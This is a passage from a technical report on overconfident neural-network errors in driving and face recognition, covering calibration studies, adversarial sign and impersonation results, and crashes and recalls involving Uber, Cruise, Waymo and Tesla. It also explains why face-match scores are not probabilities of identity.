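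Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar pattern on eight datasets of images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs moved towards a constant value, close to the best guess possible without using the input. For a classifier, this guess gives each class a score equal to its share of the training labels, so each of ten equally common classes would get 0.1.

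Driving data are much less balanced. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) used a training set with about 166,000 labelled cars, buses, trucks and people, 84% of them cars. A classifier that output these proportions for every unfamiliar object would label each one "car" with a score of 0.84, which would pass a threshold of 0.8 even though the network had extracted nothing useful from the image. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet fully predict when networks will move towards the constant answer.

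These findings are compatible with the table because unfamiliar images usually score lower than familiar ones, but a threshold that accepts nearly all familiar images can still accept many unfamiliar ones. How many it accepts depends largely on how closely they resemble the familiar images. When Hein and colleagues tested a digit classifier, only 0.3% of grey-scale photographs scored above its 95% threshold, compared with 37% of handwritten letters. Pearce and colleagues found that softmax failed mainly because unfamiliar and familiar images had overlapping features in the final layer, and less often because of the runaway growth that the theorem describes. On a road, the riskiest unfamiliar object may therefore be one that shares features with a known class, such as a person on an electric scooter.

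Training on artificial examples does not remove this overlap. When Hein and colleagues trained the ten-class network to give low scores to noise, its mean score fell from 0.80 to 0.26 for house numbers but stayed at 0.76 for photographs from the hundred other classes. Pearce and colleagues found that networks first trained on a larger collection of images had less overlap.

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports tests of networks that label each pixel of a street scene. The test images contained real road obstacles that were absent from the training data. Standard networks labelled between 63% and 77% of the obstacle pixels as drivable ground. Their softmax scores dropped only along the boundaries between classes, so the scores were as high in the middle of an obstacle as on the road around it. The researchers had trained the networks on only 200 of the 2,975 available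 images, and training on all of them might reduce these error rates.

Face recognition has no fixed set of identities. Most recent systems also rescale every face vector to the same length before comparing them, so the unlimited growth in the theorem cannot raise a similarity score. But if a strange or blurred face produces a short vector, as Pearce and colleagues found for unfamiliar images in classifiers, rescaling removes this sign that the input is unusual.

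### Fog, darkness and blur

A degraded image still has a correct label, so researchers can measure both accuracy and calibration on it. If the network's confidence scores fell to match its accuracy, degradation would cause little trouble, even though the network would make more mistakes.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, carried out an early large test of this. They distorted images in 16 ways, including blur, at five strengths each, and measured the ECE of several kinds of confidence score. Accuracy fell as the distortion increased, but scores did not fall enough to match. The results for small photographs in ten classes show how much the ECE varied across the 80 distorted test sets:

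| Method | ECE in the best quarter of test sets | Median ECE | ECE in the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 5.7% or less | 12.7% | 28.8% or more |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2% or less | 4.9% | 18.0% or more |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.1% or less | 3.7% | 11.0% or more |

Temperature scaling worked well on mild distortions but lost much of its benefit on severe ones, because its temperature had been chosen using clean images. Ensembles were the most robust, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the improvement. No method kept its original calibration under strong distortion. When a digit classifier was given images without digits, most methods still assigned high confidence to its answers.

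Recent tests on road images give a more mixed result. Mahin and colleagues trained five object detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Fog had almost no effect on accuracy, rain and snow reduced it by 16% to 35%, and darkness at least halved it. The table compares the loss of accuracy at night, measured by mean average precision, with the change in calibration error.

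| Detector | Loss of accuracy at night | ECE on clear days | ECE at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 58% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| YOLOv8m | 53% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| YOLO11m | 54% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 20.2% | 25.6% |
| DETR | 63% | 43.8% | 57.9% |

The three YOLO detectors, descendants of the grid-based detector described earlier, lost more than half their accuracy, but their ECE stayed very low because it covers only the boxes that a detector reports. For YOLO11m, about 75% of the reported people were real on clear days and 74% at night. The share of people it found fell from 55% to 36%, so most of the additional errors were missed people.

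DETR, a transformer-based detector, became less accurate and more overconfident in bad weather. It was also by far the least accurate of the five detectors in clear weather, so its poor calibration may be due more to how poorly it learned this task than to its design. The bad-weather images came from a different collection than the training images, so differences between the collections may account for part of the change that Mahin and colleagues attribute to the weather.

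Recalibration can improve a detector's confidence scores in bad weather without restoring its lost accuracy. Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kuzucu's team used isotonic regression to recalibrate a detector on street scenes with artificial fog. The location-aware calibration error fell from 18.5% to 10.0%, but the detector still located objects less accurately than in clear scenes.

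A threshold that works on average can fail in one kind of weather. Taylor and colleagues also applied their 20% limit on missed objects to real bad-weather photographs. With a single threshold for all conditions, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random repetitions. Using a separate threshold for each kind of weather solved this problem, but the car would need a way to identify the weather, and the researchers could not reliably detect fog from camera images alone.

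Another approach adjusts the temperature while the vehicle is moving. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, tested this on a small physical model car, using a network that predicted whether the car would stay on its track. A second network tried to reconstruct each camera image, and the system lowered its confidence when the reconstruction was poor. In tests with darkness, blur, a steering fault and delayed processing, the average ECE was 11.6%, compared with 18.4% for the best existing method.

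The image check also detected most of the steering and delay faults, because the car drifted until its camera view became unusual. One simple signal can therefore help detect several faults, but it gives warning of a mechanical fault only after the car has started to drift. An average gap of 11.6 percentage points is also large compared with the margins a car or an identity check would need.

### Deliberately altered inputs

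An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer, usually in a way that a person would not notice or would ignore. Kang and colleagues found that models do not drift towards a cautious answer on these inputs as they do on others. This is because the person altering the input can look for changes that raise the score of a wrong answer, whereas the changes caused by fog are not chosen for their effect on the model.

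When Hein and colleagues tested this effect, their ten-class network gave ordinary test images a mean score of 0.949, but adversarially altered copies scored 1.000 to three decimal places. An ordinary image scored higher than an altered one only about 3% of the time, so any threshold that excluded the altered images would also have excluded nearly all the ordinary ones. This was a worst case, because the researchers knew everything about the network and changed the digital files directly.

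An altered traffic sign can affect a car's recognition system only through the camera image, and it has to work from changing distances and angles and in changing light. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs could consistently fool a commercial recognition system in a car under real driving conditions. The result showed that the problem was not confined to research models, and the paper describes it as the first successful physical attack of its kind on a commercial system.

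Later tests on more commercial systems showed that an attack that works on one system may not work on another. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes the first large-scale measurement of such attacks on commercial sign recognition. Some existing attacks succeeded every time against certain functions of certain systems, but success rates across all the systems were much lower than earlier academic results had suggested.

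According to the study, a likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign and its location after recognising it. If an altered stop sign were recognisable in only one frame in ten, and the frames were independent, such a system would still have an 88% chance of recognising it at least once in 20 frames. Successive frames resemble each other, so the real chance would be lower. Storing signs can also prolong an error, because the system would need to misrecognise a false sign as real only once.

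These experiments measured whether a car recognised signs correctly, so they do not give a crash rate. A wrong speed limit on the dashboard may do no harm if the driver ignores it, but a car that adjusts its own speed could act on it immediately.

In face recognition, the most serious adversarial error is impersonation, where the system accepts one person as another. A stricter threshold might help prevent this. Engineers set the threshold using the false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. At a rate of one in a million, an ordinary stranger has almost no chance of passing as a particular person.

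Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking High Confidence* that a high confidence threshold can fail to stop deliberate impersonation. On three widely used collections of face photographs, their impersonation attempts against Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face recognition service, succeeded more than 90% of the time at a threshold of 99. Amazon recommends a threshold of at least 99 for law enforcement. An earlier method had succeeded about 14% of the time at a threshold of 90 and almost never at stricter ones, so a threshold that stops known attacks may not stop later ones.

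They also tested several open-source systems at thresholds corresponding to a false match rate of one in a million. Success rates ranged from about a third to nearly nine in ten. Even the lowest figure is more than 300,000 times the rate for ordinary strangers. The false match rate was accurate only for people who were not trying to be mistaken for someone else.

Kim and colleagues used benchmark photographs, so their results do not show how often a person could pass a staffed border gate. The results are more relevant to remote identity checks, such as those for opening a bank account online, where the person being checked supplies the image. They are less relevant to police searches, because investigators usually supply the probe image and the suspect cannot submit a crafted one.

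### Frequency, shared errors and intent

Degraded inputs are the most frequent of the three. Every car driven at night records them, so developers can collect examples and measure error rates for each condition. However, the errors tend to cluster, because fog can last for many minutes and affect thousands of consecutive images from every car on the same stretch of road. The next frame may therefore be no better than the last, so tracking software corrects fewer of the errors.

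A large fleet will encounter even extremely rare unfamiliar objects. If a certain kind of obstacle appears once in every 100,000 kilometres of driving, and 100,000 cars each travel 50 kilometres a day, the fleet will encounter it 50 times a day, or about once every half hour. Cars that use the same network will tend to make the same mistake each time. A test driver, however, could cover 50,000 kilometres without seeing the obstacle. Developers can add it to the training data once they know about it, but this does not help with the next unknown obstacle.

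How often deliberate attacks occur depends on what an attacker can gain and how many systems are open to attack. Impersonation can give access to money or documents, while altering a road sign usually brings no comparable gain. Testing on randomly collected images cannot estimate this risk, because an attacker selects the rare inputs that produce a high score. Raising the threshold makes accidental errors less common, but for an attacker it only raises the score that the altered input has to reach.

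## How a confident error becomes a driving decision

A wrong label in a car's software does no harm until the car acts on it, for example by keeping its speed when it should brake. Several stages of software come between the label and the brakes, and each works mainly from the output of the one before. If one stage omits the uncertainty about a label from its output, the later stages cannot take it into account.

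### What each stage passes on

In a conventional design, a tracker links the detector's output from one moment to the next and estimates each object's speed and direction. A path predictor forecasts where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses a path and a speed that avoid those places, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking.

| Stage | What it passes on | What it may leave out |
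|---|---|---|
| Detection | A position and a label for each object | Objects below the threshold; the scores of the other labels |
| Tracking | Speed and direction | Doubt about whether two detections were the same object |
| Path prediction | One or more likely paths | Paths that would be normal for a different label |
| Planning | A path and a speed for the car | The reasons for preferring them |

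Some designs pass on more than this. The label affects the later stages because the path predictor uses it to estimate where an object will go. Vehicles usually stay in their lane, while pedestrians may walk across it.

Suppose a detector sees a shape beside the car's lane and scores it 0.5 for "vehicle", 0.3 for "bicycle" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". Suppose also that a vehicle in that position has a 1% chance of moving into the car's path in the next three seconds, a bicycle 10% and a pedestrian 60%. Weighting each chance by its score gives

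$$0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.155$$

If the detector passes on only the label "vehicle", the path predictor works with a risk of 1% instead of 15.5%.

Passing on all the scores would solve this case but would help much less with a confident error. If the same pedestrian scores 0.98 for "vehicle" and 0.01 for each of the other labels, the weighted risk is only 1.7%. A more cautious planner that prepares for a pedestrian whenever that label scores at least 0.05 would slow down in the first case but not in the second.

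### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct what the software did. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) traces the software's wrong labels through every stage up to braking.

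The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar (a laser scanner). The system combined their data and labelled each object "vehicle", "pedestrian", "bicycle" or "other", meaning unknown. The system recorded no sensor faults during the trip. The road was dry and had street lighting, but there was no crosswalk where the woman crossed.

The path predictor gave most objects a goal based on their label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along that lane. The system predicted these objects' paths from their goals and earlier positions, but it discarded an object's earlier positions if its label changed. Objects labelled "other" had no goal. The system treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the system could use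 their movement to predict that they would cross, as long as their label stayed "pedestrian".

The table below combines the NTSB's timeline with an estimate of how hard the car needed to brake. A car travelling at speed v that will reach a point in t seconds is a distance vt away. Constant braking at a rate a stops it within v²/(2a), so the braking it needs is

$$a = \frac{v}{2t}$$

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Braking needed to stop (m/s²) |
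|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | 1.9 |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.4 |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | 2.6 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating | 2.6 to 3.7 |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 3.8 |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | 4.0 |
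| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 6.5 |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.0 |

The system detected the woman early enough to stop gently. Even 2.6 seconds before impact, stopping required braking at only 3.8 m/s², little more than half the system's design limit of 7 m/s². At 1.2 seconds, when the system first detected an emergency, stopping required about 8 m/s². These estimates are slightly low because the car was already slowing for a planned turn.

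The car had to start braking earlier than the table suggests, because Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. At the limit of 5 m/s² per second, the car took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, so it had to start about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time. At that moment, the system had labelled the woman as a bicycle and predicted that she would continue along the next lane.

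Her earlier positions would have contradicted that prediction. By 2.6 seconds before impact, the system had been tracking her for three seconds, long enough for a person to walk across about one lane of that road. But changing her label to "bicycle" erased this history, so the system treated her as a new, stationary object.

At 1.5 seconds the label changed to "other". Part of the object was now in the car's lane, and the planner prepared to steer around it to the right. Three-tenths of a second later, the label changed back to "bicycle" and the object's predicted path ran fully into the car's lane, so the plan no longer worked.

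The NTSB's report gives no confidence values for these labels, so the crash does not show that a network gave a wrong answer a high score. The frequent changes suggest that the classification was uncertain, but the system treated each new label as certain when it assigned the woman a goal and discarded her earlier positions. Tempe is therefore strong evidence for the safety argument's second premise, that planning software acts on a label as if it were settled, but not for the first.

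The situation was also familiar. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained its operators for this. More training images might have made the system's classification more stable, but the system still would not have assigned a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road.

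### Suppressed braking and the operator

When the system detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, called action suppression, for any situation that called for braking beyond the design limits. During this second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system did not alert them that the delay had begun.

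If the danger remained after one second, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. In Tempe, it sounded the alert and began to slow 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Based on the recorded speeds, removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the braking built up so slowly. If the braking had also built up four times as fast, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Uber made both changes after the crash, and the system now also brakes hard when it can only reduce the force of a collision.

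Volvo's own emergency braking was another possible safeguard, but Uber kept it switched off during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement.

This left the operator as the main safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a person with a bicycle beside the central reservation from 637 feet away.

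The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying close attention to a machine that usually works. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

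The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber originally put two people in each car but cut this to one in the autumn of 2017. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, yet it rarely checked the video from inside its cars. A person can correct a confident error only while watching the road, and long periods without errors make it harder to keep watching.

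Uber also changed the path predictor so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes and allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But it also labelled the woman correctly at 88 metres, so the simulation does not show whether the new path predictor would have worked with the old, unstable labels.

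### Braking for nothing

Uber told the NTSB that it delayed emergency braking because of false alarms. Braking for a false alarm can be dangerous because the driver behind may not react in time.

Even a very low error rate can produce many false alarms because the software checks the road so often. Suppose it checks for an emergency ten times a second and is wrong once in 100,000 checks. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so the car will brake unnecessarily about once every three hours. If a real emergency occurs once in 1,000 hours, there will be about 360 false alarms for each real emergency.

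A one-second delay removes nearly all the false alarms that last for only a frame or two. It has no effect on an error that persists, such as a shadow that looks like an obstacle for several seconds. In a real emergency, a car moving at 43 mph also travels about 19 metres during the delay before it brakes.

Uber had some reason to worry about traffic behind its cars. Its records list 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The figures do not show how many of these followed sudden braking.

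Evidence from Tesla cars suggests that milder phantom braking is less dangerous. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, spent four years investigating unexpected braking in about 695,000 of them. It closed the case in July 2026 because it found little hazard and far fewer incidents, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA had 300 reports when it opened the investigation, but received 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The affected cars stayed in their lanes and did not slow enough to cause a collision with the vehicle behind.

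Tesla had released software updates in early 2022 to address the problem. The figures do not show whether those updates also made the cars slower to brake for real obstacles, which would matter for judging the trade-off between false braking and missed hazards.

After removing the delay, Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies. But it had also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph and confined testing to a one-mile loop. A car at 25 mph can stop in about a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph, so fewer situations require emergency braking.

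### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

A driver-assistance system can warn the driver to take over when visibility is poor for its cameras. This is the kind of safeguard the third premise describes, because it works only if the system detects its own poor performance. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it. NHTSA has been investigating whether FSD reliably detects its own poor performance in glare, fog and airborne dust.

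The agency opened the investigation, PE24031, in October 2024. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes an engineering analysis as often the last step before a recall and reports that this one covers about 3.2 million cars.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian in November 2023. NHTSA found that Tesla's FSD had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or had warned the driver only immediately before the crash. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers about further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

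Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It added software to detect when the cameras were performing badly, and in June 2024 it started work on an update to that software. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA believes it may not know of every relevant crash, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search.

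The software that judges visibility can also make a confident error. If it classifies a camera view full of glare as clear, the driver gets no warning, and the detector doesn't report the vehicles it misses. The same glare can therefore make the detector miss a vehicle and keep the driver from being warned.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the confidence threshold that triggers each driver alert in this software, and for the number of correct and incorrect decisions by two versions of the visibility check (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also asked how long the system took to recognize an obscured view after it first appeared, and how long it then took to issue the alert. An outside engineer would need these figures to tell whether the system was confidently wrong or had registered doubt but warned too late.

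NHTSA also asks which updates since April 2023 reduced phantom braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more real hazards. Another question is why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its sound, which matters because a driver may not notice a correct warning.

The letter gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to answer. At that stage, NHTSA was still treating the fault as an alleged defect and had not ordered a recall.

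### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a wrong classification made a driverless car move when it should have stayed still. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise explained the second movement in the recall report it filed with NHTSA in November 2023. The car's collision-detection software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and it was designed to move the car out of traffic after some collisions. Moving normally protects the car's passengers and other drivers, but it was the worst available response for a person trapped underneath. The recall covered 950 cars, and Cruise changed the software so that cars would stay still after a similar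 crash.

The public explanation gives no confidence score for "side impact", and the NTSB's report gives none for the labels in Tempe. But here the label led to action more directly than in Tempe. The classification determined the manoeuvre, and no later stage confirmed that the space around and beneath the car was clear before it moved. Stopping for longer would have blocked traffic, but it would also have given a remote operator or a bystander time to find her.

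### Waymo's recalls

Some dangerous driving decisions come after the car has at least partly recognised the hazard. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled 3,791 vehicles in spring 2026 because they could enter flooded roads. According to NHTSA (2026), the software may allow a car "to slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded section of a 40 mph road, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that floodwater in San Antonio swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo car had needed rescue from high water in the same city on 4 April.

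The slowing suggests that the car had detected something, so the cause was probably not a simple failure to see the water. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) states that the software recognised the hazard, but NHTSA's description covers only the car's movements, which are consistent with several explanations. The system may have mistaken deep water for shallow water, which would still be a perception error, or it may have judged the water correctly but continued at a lower speed because the planner's rules allowed it.

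The label "standing water" fits both a puddle and a flooded creek, so it would not be enough to choose between driving on and stopping. The planner also needs an estimate of the depth and of how uncertain that estimate is. Waymo's first response was to restrict driving in severe weather and update its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. Neither measure depended on better perception.

Something similar happened with a school bus in September 2025. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. As with the flooded road, the car was right to slow down but should not have continued.

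Path prediction can also fail when the label is correct. Waymo recalled the software on 444 vehicles in February 2024 (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, 2024). The company said that two of its cars had hit the same pickup truck because the software wrongly predicted the pickup's movement while a tow truck was pulling it at an unusual angle. "Vehicle" would have been a correct label, but the pickup was not travelling in the direction it faced.

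Road closures have been a more persistent problem. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some of the cars had driven past signs marking closed ramps.

The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 vehicles in its fleet, one for the closed-lane problem and the other because cars failed to stay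 stopped when police officers signalled them to.

These recalls do not show how often a network gave a wrong answer with a high score. A car may drive past a closure sign because it missed the sign, matched the sign to the wrong lane, or gave more weight to an outdated map. Telling these causes apart requires the car's internal scores and plans, which the public recall descriptions do not include.

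### Driving networks that output no labels

Some newer systems replace the separate stages described above with an end-to-end network, which turns camera images directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. Tesla has described FSD in these terms since version 12, which it released widely in 2024. Such a network may not have to choose between "vehicle" and "bicycle", but it could still make a confident error that causes a crash.

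This design removes one of the faults in Tempe. An end-to-end network can represent a person pushing a bicycle as a long list of numbers without having to assign her to one category. If the network also keeps information from earlier images, a change of label cannot erase the record of her movement. Training can also teach it to slow down for shapes it cannot identify, because human drivers in the training examples did so.

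The network must still commit to one action, however, and that action can be wrong. Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane, and half the drivers in the training data steered 1.5 metres to the left while the other half steered 1.5 metres to the right. A network trained to minimise the average squared difference from their paths will choose the mean:

$$0.5 \times (-1.5) + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 0$$

This path leads straight into the obstacle, although no driver took it. Designers can avoid this by making the network score several separate paths and choose the best. But if they use softmax and every path is unsafe, a path that leads to a collision can still score close to 1.

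An end-to-end network also depends on what the cameras record, so removing the labels does not reveal a stopped vehicle hidden by glare. NHTSA asked Tesla for the FSD version involved in each crash, which may help show whether end-to-end versions fail differently in poor visibility. The fatal crash in November 2023 happened before the wide release of version 12, so not all nine crashes can be treated as evidence about the newer design.

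Errors in these networks can also be harder to investigate. The NTSB could trace the Tempe crash because Uber's system recorded a label and a predicted path at each step. A record of only images and steering commands would show that the car failed to brake, but not whether it missed the woman or expected her to stop. Some end-to-end designs produce object labels alongside the driving path, but these help investigators only if they reflect the information the network used to choose the path.

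### Comparisons with human drivers

A second objection is that automated cars do make confident errors, but people also misjudge what they see. Human drivers get tired, look at their phones and drive drunk. If an automated fleet has far fewer crashes than human drivers, replacing them could save lives even if some of the remaining crashes are strange.

Waymo has published the most favourable figures, all from its own data. Rivers reports the company's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, in Waymo's data from 170 million driverless miles, its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%.

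These claims would be a strong argument for deployment if the comparison were fair. But they come from a company with a commercial interest in the result, which depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Waymo decides where and when its cars operate, so the human figures should come from similar roads, hours and weather. Waymo responded to the floods and freeway closures by withdrawing cars from the conditions they handled badly. This protects the public, but the crash rate then covers only the driving that Waymo still allows.

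The mileage is also too small for firm conclusions about deaths. US roads have recently averaged about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a rate that would produce about two deaths in 170 million miles. A fleet with that death rate would have about a 13% chance of no deaths over that distance. Less severe crashes are more common, so comparisons based on them are more reliable.

Waymo's figures also cover only Waymo's cars. They are not evidence that Tesla's system is safe in glare, because that system uses different sensors and depends on a human supervisor. The figures do not apply to a prototype such as Uber's, which could not predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk.

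Confident errors would still matter even if an accurate average showed that automated vehicles were safer than human drivers. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over a certain distance, and an automated fleet has five. The fleet is much safer, but if confident errors caused four of its crashes, they would be its main remaining problem. The average is useful for deciding whether to allow the fleet on the road, but engineers need to know what caused the crashes to decide what to fix.

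An average over past miles is also a poor guide to a new fault that every car acquires at once, because the fleet drove those miles with earlier software. Waymo's school-bus recall applied to software versions from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. A human driver who misunderstands a school bus endangers the children at that stop, but a faulty update can cause the same mistake in every car that installs it.

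## What a face match score says about identity

The similarity score for a pair of photographs depends only on the two images, but the probability that they show the same person also depends on how many people the system searched and how likely the right person was to be among them. A police officer who reads the score as that probability can therefore be badly wrong even when the software works as designed.

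### Error rates for one comparison and for a whole search

Verification makes one comparison and identification searches a whole gallery, so engineers measure their errors with different rates:

| Rate | Errors counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | Comparisons between different people that score above the threshold | All comparisons between different people |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Searches for people outside the gallery that return at least one candidate above the threshold | All searches for people outside the gallery |
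| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | Searches for enrolled people that fail to return the right person above the threshold | All searches for enrolled people |

A higher threshold lowers the first two rates and raises the third. An investigator who has a match needs to know what share of returned matches are wrong, and none of these rates measures that.

### Why a "93% match" is not a 93% chance

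Many systems compare face vectors by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. A vendor can turn this number into a percentage with any formula it likes. Suppose vendor A adds one to the similarity s and halves the result, while vendor B uses an S-shaped curve:

$$A = 100 \times \frac{s+1}{2} \qquad\qquad B = \frac{100}{1+e^{-10(s-0.3)}}$$

A pair of photographs with a similarity of 0.56 is a 78% match on A's scale and a 93% match on B's. A pair with a similarity of zero scores 50% on A's scale and 5% on B's. Neither formula uses data on how often such pairs show the same person. A customer who doesn't know the formulas cannot convert one scale into the other.

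Commercial services also use different scales, so a score of 93 from one is not equivalent to a 93 from another. For *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025) sent photographs of celebrities and Olympic athletes to five online services (Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Luxand, Tencent and Verigram). Each service's scores formed one cluster for pairs of the same person and another for pairs of different people, but the clusters' positions differed between services. Before combining the services' scores, the researchers had to rescale them so that the clusters lined up.

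Vendors sometimes encourage people to misread a match score as the probability that the match is correct. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* quotes the president of Corsight AI, a face recognition company, as saying that police hunting an armed murderer would want to see footage "even if the algorithm is only 90 percent sure".

A vendor could calibrate its scores so that 93% of the pairs scoring 93 in a test really did show the same person. That figure would hold only for the mix of pairs in the test. By Bayes' rule, the odds that two photographs show the same person are

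$$\text{odds after the score} = \text{odds before the score} \times \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{same person})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{different people})}$$

If half the test pairs showed the same person, the odds of a match before the score were 1 to 1, so a calibrated score of 93 multiplies the odds by 0.93/0.07, or about 13. Suppose an investigator compares a photograph with one of a man who, on the other evidence, has a one in a thousand chance of being the person shown. The same score raises his chance to only about 1.3%.

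### The effect of gallery size

A false match rate that is negligible for one comparison can be large for a search. If a search makes N comparisons and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match for a person outside the gallery is

$$\text{FPIR} = 1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N$$

With a false match rate of one in a million, the results are:

| People in the gallery | FPIR | Average number of false matches per search |
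|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 12,000,000 | More than 99.9% | 12 |

The gallery in the last row is about as large as one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used in its tests. To keep the FPIR at 1% in a gallery of a million people, engineers would need a false match rate of about one in 100 million. The stricter threshold needed to reach that rate would also cause the system to miss more enrolled people.

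The errors are not independent, because every comparison in a search uses the same probe. A blurred photograph may resemble many more faces than a sharp photograph of an unusual face does. Suppose one probe in ten has a false match rate of one in 100,000 and the other nine never produce a false match, so the average is still one in a million. In a gallery of a million people, about 10% of searches then return a false match, compared with 63% if the errors were independent. But each of those searches returns ten false candidates on average.

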